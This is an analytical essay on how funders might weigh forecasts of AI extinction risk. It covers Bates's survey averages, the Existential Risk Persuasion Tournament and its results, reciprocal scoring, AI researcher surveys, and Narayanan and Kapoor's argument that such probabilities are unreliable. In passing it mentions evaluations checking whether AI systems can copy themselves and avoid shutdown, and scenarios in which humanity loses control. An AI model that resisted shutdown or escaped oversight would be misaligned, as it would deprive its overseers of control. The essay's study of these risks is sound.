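A funder deciding whether to make a grant should generally use the ordinary mean. If a thousand planets were in the situation of the example, about 125 would suffer the catastrophe, not the 32 that the geometric mean implies. A grant that removed a tenth of whatever risk each planet faced would save 12 or 13 planets on average, and a funder who used 3.2% would undervalue it by a factor of about four. The geometric mean is easier to justify when the estimates differ because of errors in people's judgement, since it can be a good way to pool several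 forecasts of the same thing. Bates averaged 42 opinions, which might differ for either reason, and he didn't insist on his choice of average.

Bates cared more about the range than about the average, and his argument is stronger here. In the example with independent steps, 73% of the mean risk comes from the one combination in which every step is at 90%. A grant is therefore worth little if it helps only where the problem is easy. The range also affects how much research is worth. If a study could establish whether the first step was 10% or 90%, the funder's estimate would move from 12.5% to either 2.5% or 22.5%, and the funder might sensibly spend nine times as much in the second case as in the first. Bates recommended spending much more on finding out whether the world is high-risk or low-risk, and in particular whether alignment will be easy. He would have moved effort away from asking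 when AI will arrive, the question Open Philanthropy had tried to answer in its two long reports of 2020 and 2021.

This advice works only if the range reflects a fact that a funder could discover. A 10% risk can be described as an even chance of 1% or 19%, or as an even chance of 9.9% or 10.1%, and someone betting on the outcome should accept the same odds either way. The first description is more useful than the 10% figure alone only if some fact about AI determines whether the risk is 1% or 19%, and research could reveal that fact in time.

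### Two contests to change funders' minds

Bates wrote his essay in response to a request from the FTX Future Fund. In 2022 the Fund put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 15% if someone developed AGI, and offered prizes to people who could change its mind about this and related questions. Bates reports that the Fund treated a move below 7% or above 35% as a major change, and gave 3% as an example of a figure that would make it change direction. His estimate of 1.6% was below both 7% and 3%, but the ordinary mean of the same forecasts was 9.7%, so the case for a prize on these terms could depend on which average the judges accepted.

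They never had to decide, because the Future Fund collapsed along with FTX in November 2022. Open Philanthropy ran its own contest in 2023 and gave Bates's essay one of the prizes. The prize shows that the judges found the essay useful, but they may not have adopted its estimate. Open Philanthropy had no institutional estimate to revise, so outsiders can't measure the contest's effect on its views. Its spending on AI safety kept rising over the next two years, so the winning essays didn't persuade it to leave the field.

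A funder who accepted Bates's estimate could still have kept funding work on AI risk. He noted that a 1.6% chance of all humanity losing control of its future is still large, comparing it to the risk of death that might make someone hesitate to donate bone marrow to a stranger. He thought most work to reduce the risk would still be worth its cost. Lowering the estimate from 15% to 1.6% would divide the expected value of a typical AI grant by about nine, so a grant that had looked a hundred times better than the alternatives would still be worth making, but one that had looked barely better would not.

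## Asking experts and forecasters: the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and later panels

Bates took his probabilities from 42 people who were already interested in AI risk, and Open Philanthropy chose Carlsmith's reviewers, so neither group represented informed opinion in general. Outsiders also can't tell how carefully each person answered. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which offered money for careful forecasts and good arguments. Its organisers included Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose long study of political forecasting led to the term "superforecaster".

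The institute recruited 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. The experts typically came from universities, research laboratories and think tanks. Participants debated 59 questions, typically for dozens of hours, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). The experts were not a random sample. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Only around 30 of the experts answered as specialists in AI.

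The tournament ran from June to October in four stages. Participants first forecast alone. The institute then put superforecasters and experts into separate online teams, later combined the two kinds of team, and finally showed each team another team's arguments. Every team wrote up the main reasons for its members' forecasts, and there were prizes for explanations that helped other people forecast more accurately. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope was that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would together produce estimates both sides could accept.

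### Paying people to predict each other

The institute could eventually score forecasts for the years up to 2030 against events. It couldn't do this for 2100, so for later years it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will answer. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) had developed the method in *Reciprocal Scoring*, with some funding from Open Philanthropy.

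Karger and colleagues explain the idea with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could write down zero without thinking, find a figure of 100 million with a quick search, or reach 500 million through serious modelling. Any of these numbers wins if all three choose it, so the prize alone gives them no reason to work hard. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the research, and all three believe that careful research leads to a single answer, Bob and Charlie can match her only by doing the research too.

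A more general version gives each forecaster a piece of evidence about the true value θ, with a random error that shrinks as she puts in more effort. Her satisfaction with a forecast f is

U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

Here f̄ is the average of everyone's forecasts, α is how much she cares about the truth, π is the size of the prize, and C(e) is the cost of her effort e. Her best forecast is a weighted average of what she believes about θ and what she expects the others to forecast. Because everyone's evidence is right on average, her own evidence is her best guide to both, and she reports it honestly. A larger prize makes more effort worthwhile.

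The assumption that everyone's evidence is right on average is a strong one. If all the forecasters have read the same misleading books, their evidence will centre on θ + b, where b is their shared error. They will then agree on roughly θ + b and still win their prizes, and more effort would only bring their forecasts closer together around that wrong number.

Karger and colleagues discuss several other ways the method could fail. A forecaster who thinks the others are biased will predict their biased answers, and one who knows something the others don't will leave it out. Friends in different groups might agree on their answers beforehand. The remedies they propose include recruiting people with strong records, keeping them anonymous and using large teams. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

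They also tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities, such as temperatures, oil prices and Covid cases, less than four weeks ahead. One group could win $100 for coming closest to the outcomes, another for coming closest to the answers of a panel of superforecasters, and a third could win it only by luck. The first two groups were about equally accurate on the main measure, and both beat the third. On a secondary measure, the people rewarded for matching the outcomes did slightly better. This is good evidence for the method when forecasters have plenty of information, but they don't have that for AI extinction.

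In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to reciprocal scoring. The method works only if more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and they have no easier way to guess what others will say. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more effort helps much when there is so little evidence to find. They add that participants in any future round could easily copy the tournament's published medians.

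Participants in the tournament gave their own long-range forecasts and separately guessed what the experts and superforecasters would say. The reciprocal score graded those guesses, so it gave participants a reason to understand each other's views but only an indirect reason to get their own forecasts right.

### What they forecast

The tournament counted an event as a catastrophe if AI killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and as extinction if AI reduced the population below 5,000. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

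| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. But only 29 experts gave estimates, and they disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave 12% or more, and a quarter gave 0.25% or less. A quarter of the superforecasters gave 1% or more, so some of them were more worried than some of the AI experts.

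These figures are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5%, because he also counted outcomes in which humanity survives but permanently loses power. Killing nearly everyone is harder than disempowering them. Some teams pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places, and that an AI would have little reason to put effort into hunting them down.

The superforecasters' low figure also partly reflects doubt about how soon powerful AI will arrive. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked for the probability of extinction if AGI arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who replied had earlier given a median of 0.225% for AI extinction by 2100. Assuming AGI by 2070, they gave 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200. The AI experts' estimate for 2100 rose from 2% to 6%, and they gave 7% by 2200. A funder who expects AGI well before 2070 should give more weight to the 1% and 6% than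 to the better-known 0.38% and 3%.

The participants who were best at predicting other people's answers tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth, the median risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, though only five experts were in this group. If people who are good at predicting forecasters are also good at predicting the distant future, the risk is probably at the low end of the range. But the superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who belong to a small community and have spent years discussing forecasts with each other. They were no better than the experts at predicting the experts' answers.

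### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that hardly anyone changed their mind, even among the most active participants, although there was money on offer for persuading others. It also reports that people who gave high risks for AI tended to give high risks for nuclear weapons and biological threats. Their AI estimates may therefore have reflected a general sense of how fragile the world is as much as anything particular to AI.

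Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find the lack of movement in participants' forecasts puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence carefully, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed. People may do this more readily when no outcome can prove them wrong for decades. Consistent with this explanation, those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried others were about the long run. The explanation is plausible, but a careful person could also make this pattern of forecasts if they expected a few calm years followed by a disaster.

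Participants who commented on the announcement gave more mundane explanations. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then waited so long for feedback that they no longer remembered the details well. Participants knew most of their teammates only by anonymous usernames. Another participant had wanted video calls and doubted that people could discuss such complicated questions in comment threads. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

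### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group and closer contact, in a project funded by Open Philanthropy. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes the project, which brought together 11 people who thought an existential catastrophe from AI unlikely and 11 who were very worried. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were experts suggested by Open Philanthropy's staff and others in effective altruism, so the study can show why the two camps disagree, but not how common each view is.

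Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worrier 31. They read background material, talked on video calls and learned to summarise each other's arguments well. They estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worriers' fell from 25% to 20%. But three of the six worriers who lowered their estimates said they did so because of the attention AI risk had received since GPT-4's release, which was not one of the sceptics' arguments.

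The institute had hoped to find *cruxes*, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worrier, on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. It noted that no single question was likely to do much better, because people who agreed that one answer would settle the matter would already disagree less.

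The sceptics and worriers disagreed much less about whether powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human performance in almost all economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median worrier gave 88%. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of some very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery, and the worriers gave 40%. They disagreed mainly about speed. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worriers gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450.

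The two groups disagreed because they started from different assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worriers pointed out that the arrival of more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. The sceptics also put little trust in long theoretical arguments and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. The groups differed over which kinds of evidence to trust, much as Karnofsky and the Singularity Institute did, and another eight weeks of discussion might not have resolved this either.

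### The first answers

By 2025 the outcomes of 38 questions from the tournament were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
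|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying these ratios would lead someone with no initial preference to favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four came from the same few years of rapid improvement in language models, so odds of perhaps 3 to 1 are more reasonable.

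Experts may also expect fast progress in whatever field they study. In the same tournament, they expected more from technology than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Experts also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air by a factor of 60, compared with 32 for superforecasters.

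Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the rule that extended the trend.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute also announced a longer-running panel of experts to forecast AI progress, which can show whether experts still underestimate it. If they do, a funder should expect powerful AI sooner than the experts predict. The funder would also have some reason to raise the experts' estimates of risk by 2100, because both groups in the tournament thought extinction was more likely if AGI came by 2070.

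### From four years to eighty

A good record on short-range questions can show that someone follows the news closely, updates sensibly and can tell a 60% chance from a 90% one, all of which probably helps with any forecast. But superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on geopolitical and economic questions that were resolved within about two years. A forecast of extinction by 2100 depends on things those questions didn't test, such as what goals an advanced AI system would have and whether anyone could stop it. Predicting AI benchmark scores doesn't test knowledge of these things either.

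The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of any long-term risk, so neither worriers nor sceptics can dismiss the other group as poor forecasters. This is only weak evidence that accuracy and risk estimates are unrelated, though, because there were just 38 questions, and on many of them people could score well simply by expecting little to happen.

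More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The extinction forecasts for 2030 will provide almost no evidence about which group is more accurate. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99.9999% chance of surviving until then and the AI experts gave it 99.98%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by odds of only about 1.0002 to 1. Narayanan and Kapoor go further, claiming that no realistic track record could reveal a habit of overestimating small risks.

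### Asking thousands, and asking differently

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed far more people, but much more briefly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, about 15% of those invited. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. This is higher than the tournament's 3%, but the survey question covered more outcomes and had no deadline.

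With a response rate of 15%, a modest difference in willingness to reply can skew the results. If 30% of researchers were worried and were twice as likely to reply as the rest, they would make up 46% of the replies. Nobody knows whether worried researchers were keener to take part or too busy to do so.

Survey results may also depend on how familiar the respondents are with AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with the field's main ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Studying the arguments may persuade people, or people who are already worried may be more likely to study them. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations, so a funder can't use it to decide whether to give specialists' views more weight or less.

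AI Impacts also varied the wording of its question. Some respondents estimated the chance that humans' *inability to control* advanced AI would cause extinction or a similar loss of power. Their median was 10%, twice the figure for AI causing it in any way. This looks like the conjunction fallacy that Carlsmith's critics worried about, although different people answered the two versions, so each person's answers may have been consistent. Mentioning a specific cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine.

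Wording affected the dates as well. In the same survey, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, which Sarma and colleagues cite for AGI. The median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues say that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the technology, but 69 years seems a long time for that alone. Even for a single milestone, different ways of asking moved the answer by 10 to 15 years.

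The largest effect appeared when the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public for comparison with the tournament. People who gave the risk of extinction as odds ("1 in X") gave estimates about a million times lower than people who gave percentages, which is the difference between 5% and 1 in 20 million. A commenter on the institute's announcement suggested that many people want to say "possible, but extremely unlikely", and that a percentage scale leads them to something like 1%, while odds remind them of lotteries.

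Another commenter suspected that the very unlikely events given as examples had lowered the answers more than the format had. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, was surprised by the size of the effect but thought it would be weaker among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts had already formed views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is probably right, but even a much weaker effect could matter. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' answers by a factor of only a thousand, their 0.38% would become about 4 in a million.

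### Whose number to use

A funder could take a weighted average of the two groups' estimates. If the AI experts' 3% gets a weight of 10% and the superforecasters' 0.38% gets 90%, the average is 0.6%. Reversing the weights gives 2.7%, about four times as much. That difference is smaller than the disagreement among the AI experts themselves, and possibly smaller than the effect of question wording.

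As with Bates's survey, the kind of average matters. The top quarter of the AI experts gave at least 12%, the next quarter at least 3% and the next at least 0.25%, so their mean must be at least about 3.8%, compared with a median of 3%.

The case for following the superforecasters is that they have proven skill and may be less prone to groupthink. But their predictions about AI were somewhat less accurate than the experts'. A commenter on the tournament also pointed out that Samotsvety, a forecasting group with an excellent record, and the forecasting site Metaculus both estimated a higher risk from AI than the average superforecaster did. The experts know more about the technology, but many came from a movement that already considered AI dangerous.

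A funder can give the experts more weight on how fast AI will advance, though they too have underestimated its pace, and give the two groups roughly equal weight on how dangerous it would be. This seems better than deferring to one group on both questions. If the funder is confident that AGI will arrive by 2070, averaging the two groups' conditional medians, 1% and 6%, gives a 3.5% chance of extinction by 2100. That estimate is only a starting point for the funder's own judgement, because it rests on about a hundred people's answers to a loosely worded question and leaves out futures in which humanity survives but loses control.

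A funder who has already decided to spend money on existential risks can support work on AI without deciding which group is right. When the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce different existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share, and they did the same with the time of 100 new researchers. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons first, in the final survey, only when they had $50 billion to divide in a world with no existing efforts. They apparently thought AI was the smaller danger but the more neglected one. One of the sceptics in the 2023 study wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." A funder choosing between AI and malaria nets, however, still has to decide whether the risk is closer to 0.38% or 3%.

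## Can a forecast of AI extinction be checked? The argument of Narayanan and Kapoor

A funder could choose between 0.38% and 3% more easily if someone could show which group of forecasters was right. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can. They say a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic: estimating the probability from how often similar events have happened, deducing it from a theory, or pointing to a record of accurate forecasts. They think none of these works for human extinction from AI, and that governments should not base policy on such forecasts.

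### Past cases, theories and hunches

If an insurer chose a somewhat different reference class of drivers, its estimate of a customer's accident risk might change by 20%, which it can tolerate. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. Philip Tetlock gives the example of forecasting in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro. No country had done so, but a forecaster could compare a Greek exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency.

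Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters have shown skill in politics, but think AI extinction has much less precedent. People have compared it with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. They say none of these is evidence about whether someone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. That slightly overstates the case, but Karnofsky's comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions could support a probability of either 0.4% or 7% for the same 20 years, depending on where he started counting.

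They illustrate deduction with a Sherlock Holmes story in which a thief smashes busts of Napoleon to find the one with a jewel inside. Holmes can put the chance of catching him that night at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out everything about the thief's behaviour except which bust holds the jewel. Estimates of asteroid risk combine past cases with deduction. Researchers extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to how often large ones happen, then use nuclear test data and a few assumptions from physics to work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI is to use the human brain to estimate how much computing power is required. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind this far shakier, and such an estimate doesn't cover whether anyone could control the resulting system.

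That leaves personal judgement. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the risk estimates of a fairly worried AI expert and a fairly unworried superforecaster differed by a factor of at least 100. Narayanan and Kapoor found that participants' reasons were speculation rather than quantitative models. One idea was that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster, and accidentally kill everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such speculation, but they see no reason to trust a forecaster's speculation over anyone else's.

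Better models would not remove the guesswork either. A forecaster must allow for the chance that a model is wrong, as Ord and colleagues recommend, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that no model can provide that probability.

### What a foundation may do that a government may not

Narayanan and Kapoor object only to using these forecasts in public policy, and accept that the forecasts may help "companies and other private decision makers". They argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that forbids companies to release AI models openly owes them an explanation, and a panel's median forecast does not provide one. A foundation that pays for research limits nobody's freedom, so it can act on a hunch if its donor agrees.

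But the argument about reliability still applies to foundations, because a guess is no more accurate when a foundation makes it than when a government does. Narayanan and Kapoor examine only the reasons why forecasts might be too high, and explain in a footnote that people who want to restrict freedom carry the burden of proof. Nobody carries that burden when a foundation divides its budget, so a foundation also has to consider why forecasts might be too low. It may waste money that could have bought malaria nets if its estimate is too high, or neglect a danger it might have reduced if its estimate is too low.

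Some foundation money also pays for policy work, and the original objection applies to that work. A foundation can decide on a hunch to support a campaign for restrictions on AI, but the campaigners still need arguments that people outside the foundation can accept.

### A hundred million forecasts

Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1%, another puts it at one in a million, and the first has the better record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor say that this better record is no reason to prefer the 1% estimate. The first forecaster may be slightly better on everyday questions but overestimate very rare events by several orders of magnitude, and they claim that no scoring rule adequately penalises such overestimates.

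They support this with a calculation about two imaginary forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. In both sets, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G also knows the true probability but never states less than 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. F is the better forecaster, but they calculate that each would have to answer about a hundred million questions under the logarithmic score, or about a trillion under the Brier score, before F had a 95% chance of getting the better average score.

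G's mistakes are hard to detect because they are rare and small. Let e be the floor, here 0.01. Only a fraction e of the questions have a true probability below the floor. On those questions, G's expected penalty is roughly e under the logarithmic score and e² under the Brier score. Averaged over all questions, F's lead is therefore roughly e² (1 in 10,000) under the logarithmic score and e³ (1 in a million) under the Brier score.

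Luck matters far more than this. Even F gets a poor score whenever an event with a true chance of 10% happens. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so the average of N scores has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N), which must be well below F's lead:

Logarithmic score: √(0.1/N) < e², so N is of the order of 1/e⁴

Brier score: √(0.1/N) < e³, so N is of the order of 1/e⁶

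When e is 0.01, these come to 10⁸ and 10¹². Lowering the floor from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the first by ten thousand and the second by a million. Including the constant factors left out of this calculation brings the figures for a 1% floor to about two billion and two trillion, so Narayanan and Kapoor did not exaggerate the difficulty of the test they describe.

The test is harder than it needs to be, though. F and G answer different questions, so one of them may score better by luck. If they answered the same questions, they would give identical answers to 99% of them, and luck on those would cancel out. Even then, most of the effort would be wasted, because only one question in a hundred concerns an event with a true probability below 1%. A tournament could ask only about such events. The first row of the table gives Narayanan and Kapoor's figures, and the other two follow from the same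 assumptions with the constants included.

| Questions that F and G answer | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different sets, all probabilities | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| The same set, all probabilities | about 110,000 | about 80,000 |
| The same set, only true probabilities below 1% | about 1,100 | about 800 |

If the true probabilities are much lower than 1%, counting how many events happen can show that a forecaster's 1% estimates are too high. Someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events should expect about three of them to happen. If the estimates were right, the chance that none happens would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a record of no occurrences would be evidence against them. Larger overestimates take fewer events to detect. At 3% per event, 99 events without an occurrence would be enough, and at 10%, 29 would be. The tournament had 59 questions,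 so a few hundred is not an unreasonable number. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong to call the systematic overestimation of rare events "empirically undetectable".

Work in statistics supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distrust of scoring rules. In *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) showed that an average score can't single out the features of a forecast that concern only extreme outcomes. But *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) proposes a separate check, tested on weather data, that can show whether a forecaster overestimates or underestimates the probability of extreme outcomes. Both papers deal with forecasts of quantities, not yes-or-no events, but counting how many of the 1% forecasts came true follows the same principle.

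### Does the scoring favour high estimates?

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring is extremely sensitive to underestimates. Someone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score and can never recover. An unsure forecaster should therefore lean towards the high end of their range.

Scoring rules differ in how unequally they penalize underestimates and overestimates of a rare risk. Suppose the true chance is 1% and a forecaster says one in a million. Under the logarithmic score, the expected penalty for this error is about 0.082 per question. If the true chance is one in a million and the forecaster says 1%, the penalty is about 0.010, roughly an eighth as large. Under the Brier score, both errors carry the same penalty, 0.0001. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) argues that current scoring methods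 do too little to punish forecasters who ignore rare disasters, which is the opposite of Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint. Both complaints are fair when forecasters are judged by the Brier score on a few dozen ordinary questions.

Even under the logarithmic score, an unsure forecaster does best to report the mean of their range, not its top. Someone who thinks 0.01%, 0.1% and 10% are equally likely to be the true risk should report about 3.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest in a footnote that the median, 0.1%, may be closer to what people intuitively mean by a belief. But a funder who decides by expected value needs the mean, for the same reason that the ordinary mean was usually the better summary of Bates's simulations.

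### From volcanoes to AI

The difficulty of finding suitable questions is a stronger objection than the calculation. Three hundred banks in one country may all fail in the same crisis, so their failures would not be independent tests. Someone must also think of each question in advance, and the most dangerous possibilities may be ones that nobody has thought of.

Even a forecaster who passes a good test may have done so by looking up how often banks fail and volcanoes erupt, which would not help with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a brilliant election forecaster who announces, without giving evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The forecaster's record on elections would not justify preparing for aliens.

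Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) say that superforecasting research, which Tetlock founded, was meant to help intelligence analysts judge probabilities better, and that this required questions that could be settled quickly. They say it was never meant to assess extreme risks. Sarma and colleagues warn that good calibration on short, well-defined questions about AI may not carry over to long, vague ones. They cite an analysis of 95 predictions of when advanced AI would arrive, in which experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had already failed.

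This is Narayanan and Kapoor's best argument, but it applies to low estimates as much as to high ones. If no track record can support an estimate of 3%, none can support an estimate of one in a million either, because a forecaster who has correctly dismissed a hundred unlikely events has not shown any skill at dismissing this one.

Narayanan and Kapoor do see a use for forecasts of AI milestones and of AI's economic effects, because forecasters' skill at them can be tested against events. But they warn that precise questions may miss what matters. When they wrote, over 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a combined 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that figure, but only because the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They thought passing such exams was weak evidence that AI could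 even replace workers.

### Can anyone do without a number?

A product manager at Metaculus, who had previously worked for the Forecasting Research Institute, wrote a reply defending the use of probabilities even for unique events. One argument is that people would otherwise use vague phrases like "very unlikely", which they interpret very differently, as a survey of 23 NATO officers showed. If one person says one in a million and another says 10%, they at least know that they disagree.

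Narayanan and Kapoor think numbers are not much clearer, because people interpret them differently too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the probability of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is about a thousand times higher than they would accept from an optimist. But the example supports using numbers. If Khan had only said that she was optimistic, nobody would have noticed that she and they meant different things by the word. Narayanan and Kapoor also needed a number of their own, roughly 0.015%, to explain why her use of it was odd.

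The reply also recommends asking people how their estimates would change after particular events. In its example, a sceptic puts the risk from AI at one in a million, but would raise that to one in a thousand if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day, which the sceptic thinks has a 1% chance of happening. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand already contributes one in 100,000 to today's risk, ten times the sceptic's total. The mistake is in the example, but it shows the advantage of using numbers, since nobody could have found the same contradiction if the sceptic had said "negligible" and "somewhat worrying" instead.

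The reply also cites the Russian invasion of Ukraine. Four days after Metaculus opened a question about it in December 2021, its forecasters gave a 34% chance of an invasion before 2023. Their estimate was 45% in late January and jumped to 70% on 11 February, thirteen days before the invasion, while newspapers were still running confident headlines that it would not happen. The forecasters did well, but Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasting in politics. Russia's troop build-up was visible by satellite, and the question had an answer within weeks.

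The reply treats changes in the estimates over time as useful in themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor had complained that repeating the tournament might produce different numbers, and the reply says that forecasts should change as evidence comes in. That is right if new evidence causes the change, but a change caused by different wording or different participants is not evidence about AI.

Its most effective point is that Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice depends on a view of the risk. They say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction, but nobody can believe this without some view of how large the risk is with and without restrictions. A reader commenting under the essay similarly objected that if forecasts are so unreliable, nobody can be confident that restrictions would do harm.

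However, a decision to fund a grant implies only that the risk is above some threshold, not that it has an exact probability. Suppose a grant is worth making only if the risk is above 0.1%. A funder who makes it is treating the risk as higher than 0.1%, but need not choose between 0.38% and 3%. If the threshold is 1%, the funder does have to choose between them, and this is the distinction that forecasters have the least evidence for. A funder can therefore take Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism seriously by looking for grants that are worth making whichever of the disputed estimates is right. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly advise governments to prefer policies that work across many estimates of the risk and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

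*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* relies on a dividing line of this kind. It argues that a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive is enough to justify urgent research and precautions. This argument is easier to defend than a precise forecast of extinction because it requires only a 1% chance of reaching a dangerous situation. It won't persuade someone who puts that chance at one in a million, and it doesn't establish how much to spend.

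### Reasons for estimates to be too high

If nobody can test the forecasts directly, a funder can ask what might have distorted them. Narayanan and Kapoor say that many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that such people can easily imagine it changing the world for the worse. They suspect that forecasters are also an unusual group, because the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism and people who worry about extinction may be more inclined to take up forecasting. They also say that giving a high probability of doom has become a way for people who work on AI safety to show commitment.

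Deference can then make a group's opinion look better supported than it is. titotal imagines a prominent thinker who makes up a figure of 5% for a new danger. Others hear it, assume it is well founded and settle on similar numbers, until 5% is the moderate position. If the thinker had said 0.1%, that might have become the moderate position instead. Suppose that a hundred experts each privately think the risk is 0.1% but give 80% of the weight to the published 5%. Each will report about 4%, and a survey will show that they agree closely. Each expert's deference is reasonable, since the thinker may know more than they do, but it is a mistake to count their answers as a hundred separate opinions.

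titotal lists other errors that could raise estimates. People tend to overestimate dangers that come easily to mind, and films about killer machines have made this one familiar. Researchers may also like to believe that they are saving humanity and not just fixing software.

In the tournament, participants who were worse at predicting others' answers tended to give higher estimates of extinction risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* reproduces figures in which the fifth of experts who predicted best put the risk of human extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1.1%, and the worst fifth put it at 32%. For superforecasters the figures were 0.4% and 7%. This pattern may arise because most people assume that others think roughly as they do. People with unusually high estimates will then guess badly, while people with typical views will guess well even if they don't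 understand anyone's arguments.

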